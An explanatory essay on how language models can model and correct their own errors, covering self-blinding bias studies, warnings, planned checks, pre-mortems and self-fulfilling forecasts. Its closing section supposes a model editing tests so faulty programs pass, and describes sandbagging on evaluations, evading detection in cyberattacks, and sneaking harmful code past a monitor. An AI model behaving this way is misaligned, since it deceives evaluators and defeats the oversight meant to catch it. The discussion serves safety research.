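Fixing the criteria first guards against fitting them to an existing preference, which is hard to detect later. Suppose the firm asks its model to choose between two accounting programs, and the model prefers the cheaper one. If it writes its criteria after reading both descriptions, it can give price a high weight and the result will look principled. Writing them first means choosing the weights without knowing which program they will favour.

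Some forms of reasoning interfere with each other. Scoring each program in a separate conversation prevents their order from affecting the choice, but the model can no longer compare them feature by feature. Splitting a long loan calculation keeps each part short, but someone has to pass the interest rate and the outstanding balance correctly from one part to the next.

### Asking a copy that hasn't seen the information

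A developer can easily withhold information from a model if they know what to remove before the model sees the prompt. Brian Christian and Matan Mazor's self-blinding study examined cases where the model has already read the information. A person in that position can only imagine what they would have decided without it, but a language model can send a prompt that leaves the information out to a fresh copy of itself and read the copy's answer.

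They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or give a promotion. Each decision came in eight versions, which differed only in the person's gender and race, and in a blind version that mentioned neither and used "they". For each prompt, they measured how strongly the model leaned towards yes:

response = log [ P(yes) / P(no) ]

The distance between a model's responses to an ordinary version and the blind version shows how much the information about race and gender changed its decision. The table gives the average distance for the two models, GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, with 0 meaning no change.

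| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, with race and gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Also an instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Also an instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Also the question of what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Also a redacted version, and an instruction to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

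A distance of 1.34 would move a 50% chance of yes to 79% or 21%. Every instruction increased the average distance, and asking the models to imagine not knowing increased it the most.

The instructions partly reduced the differences between demographic groups, but they also changed the models' answers for everyone. Qwen, for instance, said yes more often overall. A lender that only compared approval rates between groups might conclude that such a prompt had worked, even if the model was now approving loans it would have refused without seeing the applicant's demographic group.

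Some individual biases reversed when GPT-4.1 was asked what it would have decided without knowing gender and race. In a scholarship decision, it at first favoured male applicants, but with this question in the prompt it favoured female applicants by about three times as much as it had favoured men. Wilson and Brekke described the same kind of overcorrection in people.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that ran a prompt on "a fresh model instance", described as exactly the same version as the model itself. The model had to write the prompt and could leave out any information. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When asked what they would have decided without that information, Qwen used it in 8% and GPT-4.1 in 35%. Both almost never used it when told not to discriminate, although it would have been just as useful.

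The prompts the models wrote for their copies were often flawed. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but when told to ignore them, it left gendered pronouns in a third of its prompts. Qwen did so in 78%. Sometimes a model described the person but left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

For their main test, the researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves. They showed each model a conversation in which it appeared to have already used the tool and received a yes or no from its copy. Both models usually gave the same answer as the copy. Their responses were closer to their blind responses than in any other condition, and the differences between demographic groups were no longer statistically significant. So the models used a blind judgment well when given one, but could not reliably obtain it themselves.

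A blind judgment can still be poor, because the copy has all the model's other weaknesses and some decisions depend on the withheld fact. For example, a patient's sex can affect whether to recommend a screening test. The self-model needs to distinguish such cases from those where the fact is irrelevant.

The researchers also tried the method on sycophancy, using 60 disputes between a user and someone else, such as roommates who disagree about the dishes. On the same scale as before, Qwen's support for a party rose by 16.1 when that party was the user, and GPT-4.1's rose by 9.3. Qwen remained strongly sycophantic whatever instructions it was given. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 swung against the user by 5.9.

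For the blind copies, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". Access to the copies' answers greatly reduced sycophancy in both models but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 matched its copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favored the user and 76% of the time when it did not. Qwen showed a similar gap.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, which may be too strong. The model that gives the final answer has still read which side is the user's, so the original bias could influence how it treats the copy's answer without any deliberate decision. In either case, a developer can prevent the model from overriding the copy's answer by passing that answer directly to the user.

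### When a warning helps

A warning in the prompt takes much less compute than a second call to the model, so it is useful to know when a warning is enough. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, across four families of bias. The table shows the average change in each family's score. Positive numbers mean less bias or more accuracy.

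| Family | Example | Measure | Change with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing the first option in an opinion survey | Position independence | +40.5 points |
| Social | Falling back on a stereotype when the facts don't settle the question | Accuracy | +5.9 points |
| Information processing | Preferring whichever of two answers comes first | Position independence | −0.9 points |
| Judgment | Overestimating a project's chances after reading about a similar success | Accuracy | −4.4 points |

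The large gain in the first row needs some care. Huang and colleagues calculated position independence as

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is how often the model chooses the first option. In the surveys, they told the model that the options were in random order, and they also shuffled them. Suppose a model always says that living standards will "get better", wherever that option appears. If it is always listed first among three options, the score is 0. If the options are shuffled, the model chooses the first one a third of the time and scores 0.67, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Some of the 40.5 points may therefore come from the shuffling instead of the warning.

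Comparing two answers is a better test of the warning. The models were told in the prompt that the order was random and irrelevant and that they should focus on quality, but their scores hardly changed. Without the warning, order had determined the choice in 30% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen. For this error, a developer should change the order, for example by having the model read each pair in both orders.

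The effect of one general warning varied widely across the judgment biases. The warning told the models to think carefully, rely on objective facts and consider all the options fairly. It improved accuracy by 7.7 points for the illusion of control (the belief that one can influence chance events) and by 6.6 for framing. But accuracy fell by 13.4 points for the halo effect (when one good quality influences the judgment of others) and by 21 for hyperbolic discounting (an excessive preference for immediate rewards).

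In this family, an answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer to a version of the question without the biasing detail. A warning that changes a model's answers in general could therefore lower the score without strengthening the bias, much as instructions moved Christian and Mazor's models away from their blind responses. Even then, the lower score would be a good reason not to use the warning. The warning also didn't name the bias or give its direction or size, so a more specific entry in a self-model might do better.

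Huang and colleagues also subtracted a "bias direction" from the activations of the two larger models as they answered. This reduced their bias scores by 26% to 32%. For Qwen, correcting judgment biases this way also lowered performance on other tests by 19 points. Subtracting random directions reduced bias almost as much, which makes the method hard to recommend.

### Planning the checks

A plan made before a model has an answer to defend can require the model to check its work. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) wrote prompts that divide a task into three phases, following the work of the psychologist Ann Brown. The model first restates the task and plans its approach, then watches for errors as it works, and finally reviews the result. They compared these prompts with direct answering and ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using Llama 3 8B, which doesn't normally write a chain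 of thought, and Qwen3 8B, which does.

| Test and model | Direct | Step by step | Planned checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Llama | 80.7% | 78.0% | 69.6% |
| School maths, Qwen | 91.7% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Finding and correcting errors, Llama | 52.9% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| Finding and correcting errors, Qwen | 79.0% | 82.2% | 82.6% |

Planned checks made Llama considerably worse at school maths. The researchers suspect that following the three phases distracted it from the problem. For Qwen, the checks made little difference compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

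Their more favourable result comes from volunteers who compared 580 pairs of Qwen's answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The model repaired 12 of the 24 errors tracked under the planned prompt, compared with 7 of 43 under the other prompts. This difference is only a correlation, because each prompt led to a different set of errors, and those under the planned prompt may have been easier to fix. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning led to 12 errors and 3 repairs, too few for a reliable comparison.

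The volunteers also found the planned answers more trustworthy in 84% of comparisons. An answer that shows a lot of checking may look reliable even when the checks do nothing, so this is weak evidence that the planned answers were more accurate.

Elenjical and colleagues then had each model decide from the wording of a question whether it needed planned checks. On the test of finding and correcting errors, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 57.3%. The researchers attribute the drop to the model mistaking short questions for easy ones. A record of which kinds of question the model gets wrong would be a better basis for this choice than how simple a question looks.

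Their prompts include a general instruction to check for errors. A self-model could make that instruction much more specific. For example, if the firm's model tends to keep using the old payment after a loan's payment changes, the plan could include a step to compare the payment with the contract at every change. This would add a few short checks where they are most useful and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

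### Considering the opposite

A model that has no single step to check may still benefit from looking for reasons its answer could be wrong. In 1984, psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people to consider how they would have judged a piece of evidence if it had pointed the other way. This reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did, plausibly because it gave them something definite to do. The general warning in *CogBias* is closer to the instruction to be fair, so its poor results aren't evidence against considering the opposite.

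Doctors use a related method called cognitive forcing strategies, which are rules that make them pause at a set point, for instance to ask what else could explain the symptoms before settling on a diagnosis. The results have been mixed. In a controlled trial that Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues published in 2014, teaching such strategies to medical students did not reduce their diagnostic errors. Students have to remember a strategy and recognise when to use it. A developer can remove that difficulty by building the step into every relevant prompt, but the model may still fail to generate the right alternative.

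Forecasters sometimes do a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that their forecast has failed and ask why. In *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, Schwarz (2026) looked for this habit in the written reasoning of four AI forecasters on 1,367 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent they were in each piece of reasoning. The pre-mortem was among the top three in 37.8% of cases for the most accurate forecaster, an agent from Schwarz's company, FutureSearch. The figures for agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 9.5%, 6.8% and 4.3%.

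In one case, the FutureSearch agent gave an 84% chance that the US Congress would pass a temporary spending law expiring after 21 November, and Congress did pass one. The agent had also listed three ways the forecast could fail, the first of which was a months-long government shutdown.

This evidence is only a correlation, as Schwarz acknowledges. The FutureSearch agent may forecast better for other reasons, such as better research. Its written reasoning also has separate headings for the strongest arguments on each side, which would make the habit easier to spot. A proper test would run the same agent on the same questions with and without a pre-mortem.

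Naming a risk doesn't ensure that a forecaster gives it enough weight. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, models read the log of a finished attempt and predicted its score on hidden tests. The prompt asked them to name the main risk, but every model's predictions were still too high on average, by 13 to 40 percentage points. The models made these predictions after the work was done, so the results don't show how well a pre-mortem would guide the choice of approach. A developer who uses a pre-mortem should still compare its probabilities with actual outcomes.

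### A plan for one task

The borrower who gives $4,210 as her final balance is an example of how the firm could use a self-model. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the firm has tested its model on old letters and recorded that when a customer states a wrong balance, the model confirms it 24% of the time, and its reasoning gives no sign that the customer's figure influenced it.

A warning would be the cheapest remedy, but the self-blinding results give the firm reason to doubt that the model can ignore a figure it has read. Withholding the balance is possible because the calculation doesn't need it. The firm needs it only at the end, for a comparison that an ordinary program can do. The firm also knows that the model makes mistakes in long sums and sometimes misses a change in the monthly payment, so it plans for those errors too:

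1. A program removes the stated balance from the letter, along with any remark that reveals it, such as "I have overpaid by $312".
2. A fresh copy of the model reads the redacted letter and the loan contract. It lists the interest rate, the payments and the date of every change.
3. A second copy makes the same list separately. If the lists differ, the case goes to an employee.
4. A calculator works out the balance from the list.
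5. A program compares the result with the customer's figure, allowing a difference of up to one dollar. If they differ by more, the firm tells the customer that her figure is wrong.

The firm then tests both methods on 400 letters that it didn't use for the original entry. Half of them state the right balance and half state a wrong one. For simplicity, suppose the two lists always agree, so no case goes to an employee.

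| Error | Model reads the whole letter | Balance withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a wrong balance | 48 of 200 (24%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Rejects a right balance | 6 of 200 (3%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| All errors | 54 of 400 (13.5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |

The plan has blocked the error it was meant to block. The six wrong confirmations that remain would be cases where the customer and both copies misread the contract in the same way. But withholding a biasing fact can also remove useful evidence. The method now rejects more of the right balances because the model can no longer use the customer's figure to detect errors in its own calculation.

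Whether the plan is an improvement depends on how often customers are wrong. If 95% of the letters the firm receives state the right balance, the old method errs on about 4% of all letters (0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 24%) and the new one on about 7% (0.95 × 7% + 0.05 × 3%), even though the new one did far better in the test.

The two errors may not be equally serious, however. If the firm wrongly rejects a balance, the customer will probably complain and someone will look again. If it confirms a wrong balance, the mistake may go unnoticed for years. With these figures, the new method is better if a wrong confirmation costs the firm more than about 3.6 times as much as a wrong rejection.

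The firm could also change the last step so that an employee checks every mismatch before the customer gets an answer. About 11% of letters would then need a check, and most wrong rejections would never reach a customer. If the firm adopts this version, it should record the new error rates in the entry and test a fresh sample of letters whenever it updates the model.

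## Problems that arise when a system reasons about its own errors

Keeping an entry up to date is hard because the firm's model uses it to decide how to work. The entry therefore affects the error rate it describes, unlike a weather forecast, which has no effect on the rain. If the entry shows a high error rate, the model takes more care and makes fewer errors, so the entry is then wrong.

### A forecast that can't come true

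Suppose the model gets 40% of one kind of loan schedule wrong without a check, and 10% wrong when a program checks its result. Before each schedule, the model forecasts its chance of error, and the firm runs the check whenever the forecast is 20% or more.

Under this rule, no single forecast comes true. If the model forecasts an error rate of 20% or more, the check runs and the actual rate is 10%; otherwise the check doesn't run and the rate is 40%. The same problem arises with any threshold above 10% and no higher than 40%.

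Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study forecasts that influence their own outcomes. They call a forecast F correct if

F = P(Y | do(F))

where Y is the outcome and do(F) means that someone issues the forecast F. In other words, the forecast has to match what happens once it is out. One of their examples is a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that prompts a government to order social distancing, which then prevents the infections.

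A model that forecasts from its own record could hide the problem. Suppose it forecasts its average error rate over all past schedules. The check runs whenever that average is 20% or more, which lowers the average until the check stops running and unchecked errors raise it again. The average settles near 20%, with the check running on about two-thirds of schedules. The forecast then looks perfectly calibrated, even though the risk for each schedule is above 20% without the check and below 20% with it.

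The simplest solution is to make a separate forecast for each approach, such as 40% without the check and 10% with it. Both figures stay correct whichever approach the system picks, and the firm can apply its threshold to the unchecked figure. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of approach. If the causal graph allows any other connection between the forecast and the outcome, a correct forecast may not exist.

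A language model can easily break that condition, because a forecast left in the prompt may affect how the model writes. The firm should therefore keep the forecast out of the prompt for the copy that does the work. It also has to keep testing the approach it doesn't use, because its log won't cover that approach.

Another way out keeps a single forecast and adds chance. If the forecast is exactly 20%, the system runs the check two times in three:

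1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.2

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies this idea to a harder version of the puzzle. The oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether a given program's probability of returning 1 is above or below some threshold, even if the program itself queries the oracle. A program could query the oracle about itself with a threshold of 0.5, then return 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if it is "below". If the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the program returns 1 half the time. That puts its probability of returning 1 exactly at the threshold, where either answer is acceptable.

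*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that 0.5 is the only consistent value for this program. The definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) likewise allows randomness only at the threshold. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists for all such programs at once. Their proof is about ideal machines and doesn't show how to build a forecaster.

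Checking at random would usually be worse for the firm than checking every schedule, because it would get 20% of schedules wrong instead of 10%. Random checks make sense if the firm can't check every schedule, for instance because the employee who does the checks has time for only two in three. If checks take little time or money, the rule is flawed, because under it the low error rate that checking produces becomes a reason to skip the check.

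### Training a forecaster that affects the outcome

Even when a consistent forecast exists, training may not lead a model to it. Developers usually train models to forecast with a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to the true probability as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that every such rule fails in some cases where the forecast does affect the outcome. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best score is almost never the consistent one.

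Suppose a model takes more care when it forecasts more errors, so that its actual error rate is 30% minus half its forecast. A forecast of 20% would match the actual rate, and the average squared gap between forecast and outcome would be 0.160. If the model instead forecasts 27.5%, it errs 16.25% of the time and the gap falls to 0.149. The higher forecast is less honest because it overstates the error rate, but the gap is smaller because outcomes are easier to predict when errors are rarer.

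Here the distortion happens to reduce errors, but in other cases it could increase them. A model could get a perfect forecasting score by predicting certain failure and then writing nonsense, so training has to reward success as well. Boeken and colleagues show how to combine these rewards when a forecast guides a decision, by adding a suitably scaled proper score to the decision's payoff. The firm could also grade its model's forecasts on schedules where a coin flip decided whether the check ran.

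### Predicting a choice while making it

To give one overall figure for its errors, the model has to predict whether it will choose to run the check. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can sensibly predict their own choice while still making it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn think that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are deciding between. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, thinks they can.

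In Levi's argument, you clearly prefer checking to not checking, and someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if you check. You would pay any price up to $1, since you can make sure of winning. If the price you will pay measures your belief, you are certain that you will check. You then no longer consider it possible that you won't check, so a theory of rational choice has no option left to rule out.

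Rabinowicz replies that the offer of the bet gives you a new reason to check, so the price doesn't measure what you believed before. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Spohn's simpler objection that people choose the option they like best, however probable that choice is. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi agrees with Spohn that such probabilities play no role in deciding, but allows that a person could hold them without contradiction.

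Rabinowicz thinks these probabilities do have a use. Someone who is unlikely to choose an option, and doesn't find it attractive, can spend less time considering it. The probabilities can also explain why some decisions never settle, because leaning towards an option changes your evidence about its results, which can make you lean away again. The firm's model swings between checking and not checking for a similar reason. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek also rejects Levi and Spohn's view and suggests many other roles for these probabilities.

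*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) gives the example of Bob, a rebel who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. A machine may predict Bob very accurately as long as he doesn't see its predictions. If it has to show him one, that prediction will be wrong, however much the machine knows about him. The essay suggests not worrying too much about this, since the failure occurs only when the prediction affects the action being predicted.

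A system that is choosing an approach can mostly avoid the dispute. It needs the chance of error given each approach, and Levi objects only to unconditional probabilities of choosing each approach. Rabinowicz notes that an agent could have the conditional probabilities without the unconditional ones. The same conditional forecasts solved the firm's problem with the check.

The dispute becomes practical when a system may not do what it has decided to do. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses someone who has kept 30% of her exercise resolutions and is thinking of training for a marathon. A runner with a 30% chance of getting a place through a lottery faces the same odds, but Vavova argues that the first runner would be wrong to treat her own persistence like a lottery draw, because it is up to her. Ignoring her record would also be a mistake. A longtime smoker who ignores their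 own record may try to quit during a stressful month with no support, and fail.

Suppose the firm's model skips 30% of the checks it plans to do itself. Then a plan that includes a check has an error rate of

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19

and not 0.1. Levi's argument assumes that choosing an option brings it about, so for this model the real option is to plan a check, which may or may not happen. Whether a skipped check is "up to" a language model in Vavova's sense is hard to say, but the firm doesn't have to decide. It can have a program run the check.

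### When the judge makes the same mistakes

If a model chooses which of its answers to check, that choice comes from the same training as its errors. A model that always wrongly divides an effective annual rate by 12 gets no internal warning, because, as Yax and colleagues found, predictions about unfamiliar questions tend to follow how settled an answer is. Asking the model to think harder about its weaknesses won't help much if it has never had any sign that this is one of them.

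If a record of graded questions shows that a model often miscalculates effective annual rates, a program can search each new contract for the phrase "effective annual rate" and send those cases to a calculator, so the model doesn't have to detect its own weak spot. Such records help less with types of loan the firm has never handled. They also tend to correct a model's overall confidence more than they improve its ability to tell good attempts from bad ones, as the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues showed.

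A record is only as reliable as its grading. If the firm uses a second copy of the model to grade answers about effective rates, that copy will also divide by 12 and mark every answer right. The self-model would then list effective rates as a strength. So someone has to check the grader, and presumably someone else has to check that person, which looks like a regress.

There are two worries here, and the one about estimates is easy to answer. Suppose the model gives itself an 80% chance of success, but its record shows that it succeeds only 60% of the time when it gives that estimate. The firm should use 60%. That figure may also be uncertain, but if the true figure is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, the chance of success on the next schedule is still 60%, and the best approach stays the same. Doubts about the estimate matter only for deciding whether to grade more schedules.

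Checkers are more difficult. Say the model gets 10% of schedules wrong, and that on 1% of schedules every copy makes the same mistake. Each copy that acts as a checker catches 80% of the remaining errors and wrongly rejects 2% of right answers. If the copies otherwise err independently, adding more of them has these effects:

| Copies checking | Errors that get through | Right answers rejected by at least one copy |
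|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 5.9% |

The third copy removes about 0.3 points of error but adds nearly 2 points of false alarms, so the firm would probably stop at two, or even one. No number of copies will catch the shared 1%. A simple program that handles compound interest correctly might, even if it is useless at everything else, because a checker can be worse than the model and still help if it fails on different cases.

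The firm also has to test its last checker against known answers rather than another opinion. It could plant 50 schedules with known mistakes among those an employee reviews. If she finds 45, she catches about 90% of errors. If she then reviews 300 randomly chosen schedules that passed every check and finds none wrong, the true error rate among such schedules is probably below about 1.1%, allowing for the errors she misses. The regress stops there, at a small measured error rate. But this method requires some cases where the right answer is known, so the firm has to rely on somebody's taste to judge how often its model's letters are tactless.

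### Which self the entry describes

Unlike a bookkeeper who says "I swap digits when I'm tired", a language model describing its own errors needs to explain what "I" means, because the word could refer to several things with different error rates. The table uses the invented figures from the firm's earlier tests.

| What "I" refers to | Example entry | What could make it stale |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Long sums done in writing go wrong 40% of the time | Further training |
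| The trained character, meaning the assistant that fine-tuning produced | It confirms a customer's wrong balance 24% of the time | Further training, or a prompt that gives it another role |
| One conversation | It used the old payment in step 3, so the later figures are suspect | A correction, or the end of the conversation |
| The model with its tools | Long sums go wrong 2% of the time | A change to the calculator, the prompt or the surrounding software |

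All four entries can be true at once. If someone asks the model how often it gets long sums wrong, 40% is correct for the model alone and 2% is correct for the model with a calculator. The firm needs both figures to decide whether to use the calculator, but only the second to decide whether to take on the work at all.

Any of these can go out of date without the others. Knowledge that a model picks up from its training text is the most likely to, since that text often describes older models. Some later assistants have claimed to be ChatGPT, presumably because so much text by or about AI assistants came from ChatGPT.

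Suppose an update cuts the error rate for written sums from 40% to 5%. Because of the old entry, long sums will still go to the calculator, which wastes a little time. A change to the calculator can do more damage. If a new version needs a 6% interest rate written as 6 instead of 0.06, the 2% entry will lead the firm to trust results that are badly wrong.

A short test after each update would catch large changes. If an entry gives an error rate of 5%, the firm should expect two errors in 40 graded schedules. If the rate were still 5%, the chance of six or more errors would be only about 1.4%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% would take several hundred schedules, so small changes may go unnoticed for a while.

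### When a description becomes a cause

No forecast came true in the case of the check, but in other cases several can. Suppose that when a model forecasts at least a 50% chance of success on a hard schedule, it works through to the end and succeeds 80% of the time. When its forecast is lower, it gives up early, guesses, and succeeds 20% of the time. Forecasts of 80% and 20% would then both come true.

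The firm can't choose between these two forecasts by accuracy, because both are perfectly calibrated and have an average squared gap of 0.16. A model that settled on the lower one would have an accurate self-model and a record to support it, but would fail four times as often as it would with the higher one. The firm should pick the forecast that leads to more success, so it has to find out what happens under both.

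Language models seem prone to this sort of effect. The Qwen models described earlier wrote more when the prompt described them as experts than when it described them as often making mistakes. An entry such as "this model gives up on hard schedules" could therefore help cause the behaviour it describes. The firm should measure error rates with and without the entry in the prompt. It may also be safer to write entries as instructions, such as "use the calculator for sums of more than 20 steps", because they don't describe the model's character.

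One explanation is that a language model acts by predicting itself. Developers first train it to predict the next token in text that people wrote, then fine-tune it to produce the replies of a particular assistant. On this view, the model writes a reply by predicting what that assistant would write. A description of the assistant is evidence about what it would write, so the description changes the model's predictions and therefore the reply. This is a little like when a person believes they are about to pick up a glass of water and the belief helps make it happen.

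On this view, a model's forecast of its own next token can't be wrong. If it gives a 70% probability to the token that opens a call to the calculator, then under ordinary sampling it will make the call 70% of the time. But the forecast covers only that token. Whether the final balance is right depends on many later tokens and on the rules of arithmetic, so a model could predict its own output correctly and still get the sum wrong. The view is therefore better at explaining why descriptions can be self-fulfilling than at explaining how a model could know its errors. It also fits less well after training that rewards a model for results, because the probabilities then reflect what earned reward more than what any text would be likely to contain.

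A model that writes "I often slip on long sums" may only be producing the sentence its training made likely. Blandfort and Pawar's results support this sceptical view to some extent, since models' answers about themselves fitted other models almost as well. But self-knowledge can be sound even if its basis is statistical. A bookkeeper who knows that she tends to swap digits may have learned it only by counting her mistakes.

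It matters whether the statistics behind a model's report of its own errors describe that model or AI assistants in general. Researchers can test this by changing the model and seeing whether its report changes too, as the predictions partly did in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether better self-knowledge is desirable

So far the firm has only had reasons to want a better self-model. Better self-models would also be useful more widely, because models now do a lot of work that people can't easily check, such as summarising hundreds of papers. A model that could predict where it was likely to be wrong could point out the doubtful parts or approach them differently, and its users would accept fewer plausible mistakes.

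Better self-knowledge could also help with alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. Suppose a model usually behaves well but sometimes edits a test so that a faulty program passes. If it knew that it tended to do this under time pressure, it could plan ahead to avoid it, as it would with an arithmetic error. This benefit depends on the model having mostly good aims, because a model with bad aims could use the same knowledge to pursue them more consistently.

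Barkan and colleagues point out that an AI's poor self-knowledge can also protect people when a failed action would have serious consequences for the AI. For example, one failed step in a cyberattack can lead to the agent's detection. Suppose an attack needs ten steps and any failure exposes it. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. If the agent can recognise and choose steps with a 95% chance of success, the attack succeeds about 60% of the time. In practice it might not find ten such steps, but the difference is large enough to matter.

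Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence also interferes with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on an evaluation. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions but predicts that it can solve 80, including all of those 60. To score 40, it tries 40 of the 80 and deliberately fails the rest. It will get only about 30 right. Barkan and colleagues think current models would undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice. That depends on the evaluators having some idea of what score to expect, perhaps from an earlier version of the model.

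The researchers say that models' poor self-knowledge limits the current risk in several of these scenarios, but they don't argue for keeping models ignorant. They also say that calibration could improve quickly. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the limit may already be weaker. Some of the models also became much more selective after a few failed contracts, which suggests that an agent might learn the caution it needs while it works. The researchers propose testing how confident models are before they try to get harmful code past a monitor, which would measure the dangerous use of self-knowledge directly.

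Developers can often get the benefits without giving the model knowledge of its own errors. The firm can keep the error rates in a database that the model never reads and have a program use them to choose the approach. This works for loan schedules, where the firm sets up every step. It works less well for an agent that plans its own work over several days and keeps notes on what succeeded, because the agent can build a self-model from those notes.

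Ignorance is also a weak safeguard when a single success is enough to do serious harm. If an overconfident agent attempts harmful actions one after another, each with a 50% chance of success, and is caught at its first failure, it will on average have succeeded once by then.
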